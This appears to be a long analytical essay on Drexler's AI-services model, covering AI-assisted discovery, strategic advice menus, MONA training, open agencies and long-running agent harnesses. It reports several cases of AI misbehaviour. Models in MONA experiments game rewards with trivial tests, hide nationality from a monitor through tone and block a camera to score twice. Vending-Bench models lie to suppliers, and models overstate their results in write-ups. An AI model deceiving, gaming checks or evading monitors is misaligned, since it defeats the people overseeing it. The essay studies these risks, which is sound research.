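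*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists gave Claude a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and one brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA). Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, copies of the model planned tasks, reviewed each other's work and opened new tasks. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read. The system that Anthropic announced came from a detour, when one copy was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and spotted a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared the pattern with known systems and searched the literature for it.

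That detour is the best evidence here that a bounded run can respond well to a surprise. The copy changed what it was looking at, and the search still ended with reports. But the copy was following up a promising oddity within its brief, which is easier than concluding that the brief was mistaken.

According to Anthropic's technical report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), people did not intervene in the search, but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI systems like Claude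 are very good at grunt work when experts organise it.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the claim to discovery. His team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and says it had known about the repeats for more than a year. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had shared its research with Claude. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberate copying, but thinks it more likely that earlier knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the announcement suggested.

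The dispute affects who deserves credit more than the case for services. If Claude reached the pattern independently, it chose something that specialists had considered worth years of work, which is a sign of good judgement. If the brief or the training data pointed it there, people did more of the choosing. In both cases, Anthropic's scientists decided which enzymes to search for and which reports to pursue. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does, so it was too early to judge the choice.

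In mathematics the direction is often public. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes two papers in number theory, released in December 2026, that came from Cogentic, a team of AI agents at Google. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work. The conjecture concerns number systems in which factorisation goes wrong. Among numbers of the form $a+b\sqrt{-5}$, with whole numbers $a$ and $b$, for example,

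$$6 = 2\times 3 = (1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$$

and none of these factors divides further. An object called the class group records how badly unique factorisation fails in each system. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often various class groups occur. The agents proved a case involving the number five. For a large family of such systems, the average number of elements in the class group that return to the identity when multiplied by themselves five times is exactly 2. The identity itself always counts, so there is one other on average.

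*谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！* (新智元, 2026), from a Chinese outlet, names Pagano as the only human collaborator and reports that mathematicians proved the corresponding result for three in 1971. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) credits the arguments to Cogentic. Pagano's guidance may have saved the agents a lot of searching, or very little. But Cohen and Lenstra had chosen the question long before, and other mathematicians had confirmed its importance by working on it for decades.

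Cogentic does not always need a mathematician's guidance. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a week earlier the system had produced six papers with no human involvement beyond the first prompt. One proves that a new method can factor whole numbers faster than any earlier method with a proven speed. So the system can choose and abandon lines of attack by itself once it is given a mathematical problem. The papers are weaker evidence that it can find a new problem that mathematicians would want to spend decades on.

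### What a quick test makes possible

Protein designs take longer to check than mathematical proofs, but the test is still clear. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, people chose 15 target proteins and Claude designed molecules to bind to them. For each of two models, more than 20% of the designs worked, with success rates on individual targets ranging from 0% to 90%. The laboratory could measure whether a design worked, so nobody had to decide whether it was interesting.

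Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that people can verify and on open-ended ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the Kirgis study, similarly reports that AI systems have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, but that much of AI research is broader than that. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan all worked on the Kirgis study, so their essay is not independent support for it.

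A simple calculation shows why checking matters so much. Suppose one idea in a hundred is good. A system that can test each idea cheaply and reliably will find at least one good idea among 300 with probability $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. It needs patience and very little taste. Now suppose it has no test, only a judge that accepts 70% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones. The share of accepted ideas that are good is

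$$\frac{0.01\times 0.7}{0.01\times 0.7+0.99\times 0.3}\approx 2.3\%$$

If the system considers 3,000 ideas instead of 300, it accepts ten times as many, but still only about 2.3% of the accepted ideas are good. Without a better judge, an agent that works for a year produces a longer list than a service that works for a day, but the share of good ideas stays the same.

An agent could run slow experiments on the ideas it accepts and learn from the results, but it would get those results no sooner than anybody else. If a cancer project takes five years, an agent that has managed a charity's money for ten years has seen the outcomes of two rounds of grants. A charity that keeps records and calls a service before each round can give the service the same outcomes. The lack of a quick measure of success also limits how well developers can train either the agent or the service.

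A clear score does not guarantee success, however. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. Each method's gain could be measured, and the models had thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may explain part of its low score. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

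Here the models could measure their progress but still did not find the important idea. A score can be used to rank attempts, but not to come up with a new kind of attempt. If most small changes to a known method bring small gains, a system can keep improving its score without coming near the better method.

Both models' write-ups also overstated their results, whereas in the Kirgis runs the system dropped claims that its experiments did not support. Overstatement is a serious problem for a service whose client reads only the final report, because a client who chose the next project from such reports would keep funding lines of work that had already failed. When a result has a score, the client can guard against this by recalculating it, but a claim that a question is important can't be checked that way.

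Long engagement might eventually give an AI system the judgement that Polanyi described, and memory alone could in principle provide it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they learned. The models did not improve, even though the game has a clear winner. Until models learn more from experience, running one on a research programme for years will add little to its judgement.

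## Can AI plan strategy while people keep the decision?

Strategists, like research funders, get little feedback on their choices, and the people they advise may disagree about their goals. Drexler proposes that AI services work out the possible courses of action and that people choose among them. He does not expect an AI system to settle disagreements about goals.

### A conversation that ends in a menu

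In the Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler models planning on engineering design, because a designer also has to achieve particular ends with limited means. Suppose a ferry company learns that the government will build a bridge across its main route. The directors tell a conversational service what they want to save and what they could give up. Another service turns this into a specification with objectives and limits, which the directors can refine. The core of the process is a loop Drexler calls generate-and-test, in which services propose a plan, simulate it, score it against the specification and try again. Other services keep a library of earlier plans to build on, and compare finished plans with competing ones.

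Drexler thinks the plan improves when the directors take part in this conversation, since finding out what people want is part of the work. The services can help by asking questions, raising concerns clients often forget, and dropping plans whose side effects people would clearly reject.

Drexler also expects competition to put little pressure on people to hand strategic decisions to AI, because quality matters more than speed in strategy. Competition may push them to hand over tactical decisions, such as when to launch a defensive missile or sell a share, because a slow response can cause losses. If the ferry directors take two weeks to choose a plan that takes two years to carry out, an instant decision would save only about 2% of the total time. In Branwen's example of the trading firm, where approval took up half of the time, it would save half. Leaders can also approve a strategy that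 allows immediate responses to certain events, and in an emergency they can pick from the proposed options by instinct. Drexler reasons that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people lose little by keeping the choice.

The menu lists the costs, benefits and risks of each option without combining them into one score, because people may not agree on how to weigh them. Drexler would apply the Pareto criterion, which removes an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This can leave a long menu. If a system generates 1,000 options whose costs, benefits and risks are unrelated, about 29 remain on average, and with five criteria instead of three, about 157 remain. Plans that cost less usually bring smaller benefits, which makes the list even longer. The directors will probably read only a handful, so the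 service that picks the handful has a lot of influence, even if every figure on the menu is accurate.

### Two advisers

Drexler worries about advice designed to win acceptance. Suppose the ferry company's adviser has two plans. Plan A moves the fleet to a new route and would be worth £100 million, but the directors are attached to their home port, so it has only a 20% chance of adoption. Plan B cuts fares, would be worth £60 million and has a 90% chance of adoption.

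If the company scores the adviser on results, the adviser chooses a plan $x$ and a wording $m$ to maximise

$$J_{\text{results}}(x,m) = p(x,m)\,\mathbb{E}[V(x)]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the directors adopt the plan and $V(x)$ is what the plan earns if they do. Plan A scores $0.2 \times 100 = 20$ and plan B scores $0.9 \times 60 = 54$, so the adviser backs B, although A is the better plan. It can do better still by changing the wording. If it can raise A's chance of adoption above 54%, it will recommend A, and every further percentage point is worth another £1 million to its score. It therefore has a reason to play down A's risks or to frighten the directors about staying where they are.

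Suppose instead that the company scores the adviser on how accurately it predicts what each plan would earn if the directors adopted it. The adviser gives an estimate $\hat v(x)$ for every plan and minimises

$$J_{\text{accuracy}}(\hat v) = \sum_x \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat v(x)-V(x))^2 \mid x \text{ adopted}\right]$$

The average squared error is smallest when each estimate equals the plan's average outcome, so the adviser reports 100 and 60. The probability of adoption does not appear in this formula, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the directors. They may still choose B because they love their port. That would cost the company £40 million in expected value but would not affect the adviser's score.

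This objective is hard to put into practice because nobody sees what the rejected plan would have earned. If developers score only the plan that the client adopts, the adviser again has an incentive to steer the client. Suppose plan A's outcome has a standard deviation of 30 and plan B's has one of 10. Even with perfect estimates, the expected penalty is 900 if the client adopts A and 100 if the client adopts B, so the adviser scores better when the client chooses B. Developers could avoid this by training the adviser on past decisions in which it had no part, a restriction like the one on feedback in the Scientist AI design. However, companies that made bold moves in the past may have had good reasons to expect success, so their results may overstate what the same moves would earn for a company without those reasons.

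Drexler also expects competition often to favour manipulative systems unless something counteracts it. A firm that earns money when clients like its advice in effect scores its adviser on $p$ alone, which favours B regardless of B's value. He compares this with news stories that attract attention by being false. His argument therefore shows that developers could build an honest adviser, but not that clients will use one.

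### Plans that the client could not have made

An honest adviser may still propose a plan with a flaw that its client can't see. Yudkowsky raised this objection in 2012 to Karnofsky's idea that AI should show people its plans and leave the action to them, arguing that people cannot see what is wrong with a plan they could not have made. A driver can tell from the map that a route leads to the wrong town, but the ferry directors cannot so easily judge a plan that rests on a simulation of thousands of customers and rivals. The menu also lists only the risks that somebody thought to look for.

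One reply is that checking a plan is usually easier than making one. Drexler adds that some AI systems can examine the plans that others propose, and that this should still work when both are far more capable than people. But the work on debate shows that such checking is reliable only when small errors cannot easily overturn the conclusion, and many strategies depend on a few uncertain assumptions about an opponent. If a plan is too large to write down, there may also be no whole plan to check.

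People who accept Yudkowsky's point can still use the menu, but they have to either accept some plans on trust or reject every plan whose merits they can't follow. Rejecting such plans is safer, but it will also rule out some good ones. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a way to train AI systems to propose only plans that people can follow.

### Training on foresight

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose each action $a_i$, in state $s_i$, to maximise its immediate reward plus the rewards it can expect later:

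$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the final step and $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. A system trained this way can learn to take a step only because it makes a later reward easier to get, perhaps by misleading the people who give it. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be:

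$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval. The system can still learn long-term plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight and not from what worked.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward if the tests were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and another if the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, which often all had the same answer, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests it had never seen.

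In the second environment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from its own version whether to approve each loan. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to signal it through tone, which the monitor did not detect. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but said an English teacher's identical finances needed "careful consideration". When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply, which confirmed that nationality was driving its decisions. The model trained with MONA was unaffected by the change and scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

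In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hid the information, so the concealment did not depend on the penalty. The model probably tended not to mention nationality even before training.

The third environment was a simple grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The system was supposed to push one block into the hole, after which the camera would end the game. With a long enough planning horizon, it learned to block the camera's view with one block and so score twice. A one-step horizon, as in MONA, prevented this. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they could still find one that gave good performance without cheating.

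MONA lost its advantage when approval depended on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and based approval on the result. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to it. The overseer therefore has to judge a plan before seeing its outcome. A developer could consult an expert team or a prediction market to improve that judgement, but traders who noticed the hidden signal might correctly predict a high score without warning anyone about the signal.

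Farquhar and colleagues admit that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than ordinary training. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo, which in 2016 played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who shared the players' first opinion would have trained the program not to play it. Rejecting surprising moves has no benefit in Go, which has a perfect measure of success, but a surprising strategic plan may be brilliant or may only look good by a faulty measure. Farquhar and colleagues think current systems probably don't need MONA, which they developed for much more capable ones.

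A strategy memo may be a single step, which would limit what MONA can do for an adviser. The paper proves that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but the system still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval. It would have no reason to plant something in this year's memo to make next year's goals easier to reach. It could still reword plan A to impress the overseer. Scoring on accuracy is meant to prevent this, so a developer would probably need both MONA and accuracy scoring.

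### The executive with nothing to add

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo argues that a company has no reason to employ a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice or on the way another AI system carries it out. He expects companies to merge these services into one system that makes decisions and takes actions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

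Shah replied by comparing the client to himself driving with Google Maps. He nearly always follows its instructions, but checks that it isn't sending him down a closed road. He agreed that people would hand over decisions that need a fast response, as in surgery or combat. For strategy, he weakly expected them to keep nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped achieve things like curing cancer and ending global poverty. He anticipated the objection that companies run by AI would beat the others, and answered that a person who only checks the AI adviser need not slow a company down much, because the adviser does most of the thinking.

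Shah's comparison works well for speed but less well for quality. Suppose a menu has two options and the AI system recommends the better one 90% of the time. A director who overrules it at random in one case out of ten ends up with the better option $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$ of the time. Overruling helps only if the director is right in more than half of those cases. A driver can be right that often because a closed road is easy to see. A director sometimes has similar knowledge, such as that a union will never accept a new route, but may not recognise a bad assumption about next year's fuel prices. Directors who have followed the system's advice for ten years may also lose the experience needed to spot its mistakes.

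The driver still chooses the destination. If the ferry directors care only about profit, an AI system can pursue that without them, and Ngo's argument is strong. If they also have to decide whether a small island keeps its winter service, they are choosing what the company is for, and accuracy doesn't settle that. So his argument applies more to companies that compete on profit than to charities or governments, though even governments may feel the same pressure when a rival state hands over more of its decisions to AI.

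### Evidence from plans and businesses

Researchers can test the quality of a single plan fairly quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) used data from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition to compare language models with people. The models wrote and judged business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors did. This is encouraging for Drexler's menu, but the researchers assessed the plans on paper and did not follow businesses that might have used them.

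In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested advice over a longer period and left the decisions to the people receiving it. They gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an adviser based on GPT-4 and the others a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had made no difference to revenue and profit on average. It had helped owners whose businesses were already doing well and hurt those whose businesses were doing badly. The models in both studies were far weaker than those of late 2026, but if this result holds for stronger models, offering good options will not be enough for clients who choose badly among them.

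Somebody also has to carry out a plan and revise it. Most recent tests look at this sustained management by letting an AI system run a simulated or real business without a person choosing between options. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), models ran a simulated vending machine, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered when they had not arrived, could not stock the machine, and announced that the business was closing. It then complained that the simulation's continuing fees were unauthorised. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic said the model came close to success but failed in some curious ways.

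Models have since become much better at this. Andon Labs, the evaluation company behind the simulation, released a harder version, described in its *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year, with suppliers who may try to cheat it. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times the best model's result. The estimate does not come from people playing the game.

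The instructions tell each model that only its final bank balance counts, so each is like the adviser scored on results. Some models manipulated people they dealt with. Opus 5.5, which was paying $1.35 for a soda, told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods that nobody had charged it for. But GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied, so a model did not have to lie to do well. The models deceived suppliers, not the company they worked for, and the tests do not show whether they would mislead a client.

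*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test of sustained management. Each model started with 40,000 yuan and ran 20 vending machines in places like factories, campuses and offices for 180 simulated days. The machines shared a warehouse, orders took three days to arrive, and sending somebody to restock a machine cost 35 yuan. The researchers compared the models with a fixed-rule program based partly on a 1951 formula that weighs the cost of running out against the cost of unsold stock. The table shows what each system had at the end and how full it kept its shelves.

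| System | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Average share of shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% |
| Program with fixed rules | 211 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% |

All the models made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs. The others mostly failed to learn from experience. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for a month, although it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. GLM-5.3-Flash made four restocking requests, each for four units of a product, when the warehouse had only three left. It corrected itself, but repeated all four requests five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly per day near the end than near the beginning, although the simulated conditions also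 changed over that time.

A program with no general intelligence did well because people already understood the problem and had good rules for it. A firm whose market is about to disappear, like the ferry company, has no such rules to follow. Choosing what to stock and when to deliver it is also closer to tactics than to strategy, and the models in these simulations never had to decide what kind of business to run.

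Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, comes closer to strategy because the models thought of the businesses themselves and ran them in the real world. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. They included a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a translation service. All 15 lost money. Claude's businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, while Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, although it made no sales. It spent only about $65 per business on advertising. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, and over such a short period, ranking the models by profit mostly rewarded the one that spent the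 least.

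## Does the component that coordinates the services become an agent?

When a collection of services takes on a long project, a coordinator has to divide up the work, check it and combine the results. Ngo suspected that a coordinator good enough for complex new projects would itself be the kind of agent that Drexler hoped to do without.

Ngo starts from the model's premise that some combination of bounded services can do almost any complex task. Finding the right combination for a task that nobody has done before takes a broad understanding of the world. The coordinator also has to carry out and monitor complicated plans, so its developers would probably have to train it on episodes as long as those plans, which can be of any length. Ngo accepted that developers can keep many services short-sighted, but he doubted that they could do the same for the one that allocates all the others. If that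 service acquired a goal, it could use every other service to pursue it. Better services would increase the danger because the coordinator could do more with them.

Shah answered that a service can be broad and still bounded, as translation is, and agreed that a service with long-term goals would be dangerous. He thought that even then, people could look at which services the coordinator calls for each task and limit the information each one receives. If a coordinator planning a ferry route began calling a service that writes to politicians, people could see this in a log of its calls.

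### How much a coordinator has to know

Drexler replies that managing a project across several tasks overlaps little with the knowledge those tasks require. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little to do with each other, so different people can learn them at the same time, and merging the two jobs would bring little benefit.

Drexler also points out that networks can learn to divide labour. In a translation network from 2017, a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few "experts", small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The experts started out alike but specialised during training in particular aspects of grammar and meaning. This supports his view that even tasks that seem indivisible have parts. But the division arose through training rather than human design, and Ngo expected that kind of division to win.

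For matching tasks to services, Drexler suggests something close to a lookup. A network turns each task and each service into a list of numbers, so that similar things get similar lists. The system then picks the service $s$ whose list points in nearly the same direction as that of the task $t$, measured by

$$\cos(t,s)=\frac{t\cdot s}{|t|\,|s|}$$

Suppose two numbers describe each job and each service, one for translating and one for teaching. Explaining a German chemistry article to an English pupil might be $(0.6, 0.8)$. A pure translator at $(1, 0)$ scores 0.6, a pure tutor at $(0, 1)$ scores 0.8, and a bilingual tutor at $(0.8, 0.6)$ scores 0.96, so the request goes to the bilingual tutor. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers. If no service matches well, the request goes to a service that develops new ones, which takes longer.

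A lookup like this needs no goal and no memory, but somebody has to state the task first. On a new project, identifying the tasks is the harder part, as Wentworth argued. Drexler's reply also covers only what a coordinator has to know, not how much power it has. A chief executive has more power than any of the company's chemists despite knowing less chemistry, so a coordinator with modest knowledge could still be the component to worry about.

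Shah's other reply was to build the coordinator itself out of bounded services. One call could propose how to divide the project, another could assign the pieces, and a third could check the results and recommend the next step. No call would run for months. Ngo had expected this answer and doubted that the arrangement would be competitive. The arrangement also needs something to carry the project from one call to the next, and whatever does that might hold the project's goal.

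### The open agency

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler describes a division of this kind in more detail. He compares a single agent, which both plans and acts, with an "open agency", an organisation in which different components propose, judge, choose and act.

| | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent, by default including a drive for power | Prompts that people give to several planning models |
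| Plans | Inside the agent, perhaps unreadable | Many written proposals, most of which people discard |
| Actions | The agent's own, perhaps against opposition | Small steps by several task-focused systems |
| Control | People face one powerful system that may deceive them | Several independent monitors guide changes to the plan |

One of Drexler's examples is building a factory. A firm might give several models the same objective and budget and receive 20 plans. Other models would criticise the plans, and the directors would choose one. Separate systems would then order equipment and manage contractors, each with its own schedule and budget, while others audited the work and reported problems that might require a new plan. A model that wrote one of the 20 plans would not carry it out. It would also have no goal of its own to defend, because the directors would set the goal in the prompt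 and could change it the next day. He thinks a single agent is fine for driving or playing board games, where decisions come fast and one person would normally do the whole job.

Drexler stresses that the open agency model divides roles rather than ability, so a very capable system could fill any or all of the roles. This answers the complaint that an open agency would be too weak, but it leaves the other half of the dilemma about strong and weak services. Soares objected directly to Drexler that one part may be strong enough to contain the whole alignment problem. The planner is the obvious candidate. A model able to design a better drug factory than any human team could also design one with a step whose real purpose nobody notices. The planner would not need to act, because other components would carry out the plan as written.

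Drexler allows that the parts may be strong, and relies on the difficulty of conspiracy. A planner with a hidden aim has to get its plan past critics and rival planners, and any that doesn't share the aim could expose it. Large human conspiracies tend to fail for this reason. Drexler thinks developers can prevent conspiracies better than human organisations do by deliberately making the systems different, which "can almost guarantee" that they fail to coordinate against people. His answer depends on how different the systems are, and on whether the people choosing a plan can recognise a flaw once a critic points it out.

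### How a project runs for days

By 2026 developers were running projects much like the imagined year of one-hour calls. According to Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, the basic difficulty is that each new session starts with no memory of the one before. Developers usually solve this by keeping the project in files.

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes one case in full. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a program that predicts the statistical pattern of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. A trusted program called CLASS already did this, but he wanted a version that could also calculate how its predictions change when the assumptions change, which makes it much faster to fit theories to data. He understood the science only in general terms and could not have written the program himself in a reasonable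 time.

He began with a written specification. He worked on it with Claude until the plan seemed satisfactory, then saved it in a file that the software keeps in the model's context. The specification required the new program to do everything CLASS does and to agree with it to within 0.1%, about as closely as the field's two standard programs agree with each other. OpenAI's engineers did something similar with Codex, the company's programming system, in a 25-hour run that produced a complete design tool from scratch. According to *The ExecPlan Pattern* (Vaughan, 2026), one file set out the goals, what Codex should not attempt, the hard limits and the conditions for being finished. Three others held the milestones in order, the working instructions and a log.

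The second ingredient is a progress file. Mishra-Sharma's file listed what was done, what was not, and which approaches had failed and why. An entry might record that one method of solving the equations had not worked and name its replacement. Without such entries, he notes, later sessions repeat the failed approaches. *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives a template that also has a section for surprises, with the evidence for each, and a log of decisions with reasons.

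The software then starts a session, which reads the files, does a piece of work, updates the files and ends. AI Engineer (2026) describes an arrangement that Anthropic engineers developed in 2025. The first session turns a vague request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. Every later session follows a fixed procedure that begins with reading the progress file.

The system can use tests to check whether it is making progress. Mishra-Sharma had Claude continually compare its program with CLASS as it worked. For a while Claude tested the program under only one set of physical assumptions, so it missed errors that appeared only under others.

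The last ingredient is a rule for stopping. Mishra-Sharma describes a loop that sends the model back to work whenever it reports that it has finished, until it confirms that it has met the 0.1% target or has completed 20 rounds. His example request for time on a shared computer also has a 48-hour limit. After a few days, Claude's program agreed with CLASS to within 1% on its main outputs. It did not match CLASS well enough under some conditions, but he estimates that Claude did months or years of a researcher's work in that time.

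Some projects have no coordinator. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 copies of Claude worked on one body of code over nearly 2,000 sessions. For about $20,000, they produced a compiler (a program that translates other programs into instructions for a chip) that could compile the Linux operating system. *How Claude Built a C Compiler (with Agent Teams)* explains that no manager assigned the work. Each copy looked at the tests, notes and records and usually took the next most obvious problem, which it claimed by writing a small text file in a shared folder. InfoQ (2026) reports that the version-control software detected the clash if two copies claimed the same problem.

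This counts against Ngo's expectation, because nothing in the project understood the whole and directed the rest. But a compiler project has an unusually good guide to what needs doing, because tests can show whether programs compile correctly. A ferry company facing a new bridge has no such tests. Mishra-Sharma thinks the method didn't suit even his own project, because a small error in one stage of the physics affects everything after it. He recommends a single agent that works through the stages in order and calls helpers when it needs them, which is much closer to Ngo's coordinator.

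### Is the whole thing an agent?

One common test of agency, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether people can predict something more easily by treating it as having beliefs and desires. owencb (2024) notes in *Decomposing Agency* that cats and countries both pass this test. Carlini's project also passes, because someone could predict its next week of work much better by assuming that it was trying to compile Linux than by studying the 2,000 sessions separately.

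An agent in the stricter sense used here must have a goal of its own. The system in the compiler project worked for a long time and got round obstacles, but Carlini supplied the goal, and the goal persisted because a program kept starting new sessions on the same task. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that a system can keep its knowledge and skills for a long time without any continuing self. He grants in a footnote that some design choices create systems with persistent goals, and he counts these among the risks that designers and governments have to manage. A goal in a file that a loop keeps returning to is a mild case of a persistent goal. Whether it becomes serious depends on who can change the goal, what ends the work, and whether the parts share an aim that nobody wrote down.

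### Who can change the goal

A person can edit a goal stored in a file, but nobody can open a neural network and edit an aim that training has put there. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that in Codex the text of the goal serves as both the starting instruction and the test of completion, and that the user can edit, pause or delete it during the work. Memory can be corrected in a similar way. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* recommends keeping notes in a folder under version control, so that a person can see each change and what Codex selected as important enough to record.

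But the system can often write to these files too. Mishra-Sharma mentions that Claude can edit its own instructions as it works. erbanku read Codex's code and reports in *Codex /goal Implementation* that the model can create a goal and mark it complete, but cannot pause or resume one. In a 2026 Anthropic test, a planning call turned a one-sentence request for a video-game maker into 16 features over ten stages of work, including an AI assistant for designing levels. The planner was following an engineer's instruction to be ambitious, but it still wrote most of the specification. If it also revised the specification each month for a year, the project could end up far from the original request without any single revision looking important.

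Developers can prevent this by keeping the original goal in a file that the system can read but not change. Telling the system to leave the file alone is weaker, because written limits can fail. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had read routine instructions much too broadly. Anthropic's engineers stored their feature list in a format that models were less likely to overwrite, but AI Engineer points out that the format doesn't stop them from doing so. For passwords and access keys, Anthropic took the stronger approach and put them where the code that Claude writes can't reach them. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that giving a model a key with narrow permissions relies on an assumption about what the model can't do with it, and that such assumptions become less safe as models improve.

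A readable goal also protects people only if someone reads it. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* describes such a run as a background task that the user doesn't need to monitor. Mishra-Sharma followed his project on his phone, sometimes while queuing for coffee. Ngo had argued that a person in this position can only stop the system, like a board of directors whose chief executive makes the real decisions. Shah replied that boards have much more control over chief executives than anyone would have over a superintelligence with its own long-term goal. Occasional checks are probably enough for a scientific program, since version control lets people undo any change, but a firm building a factory can't undo a bad foundation so easily.

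### What ends the work

The systems in these projects tended to stop too soon, whereas the agent that Soares fears would treat an attempt to switch it off as one more obstacle. InfoQ explains that a model given a long and complex problem may solve part of it and then stop to ask a question or report its progress, which is why Carlini put Claude in a loop. Mishra-Sharma calls this tendency "agentic laziness". In both projects, much of the systems' persistence came from a few lines of ordinary code, and the work would soon stop if somebody deleted them.

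Codex's goal mode has stopping conditions built into the software. According to *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026), a goal can be in progress, paused, achieved, blocked by something outside Codex's control, or out of budget. When the budget runs out, Codex writes a summary and stops. The weak point is that the model usually judges whether it has achieved the goal, so OpenAI advises users to name a result that Codex can verify, such as passing the tests written for an earlier version of a program. A strategy or a research programme seldom has such a result, so the budget has to be the main limit on the work. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* warned that even if every component behaves well, the ones that secure larger budgets will tend to have more influence over the whole.

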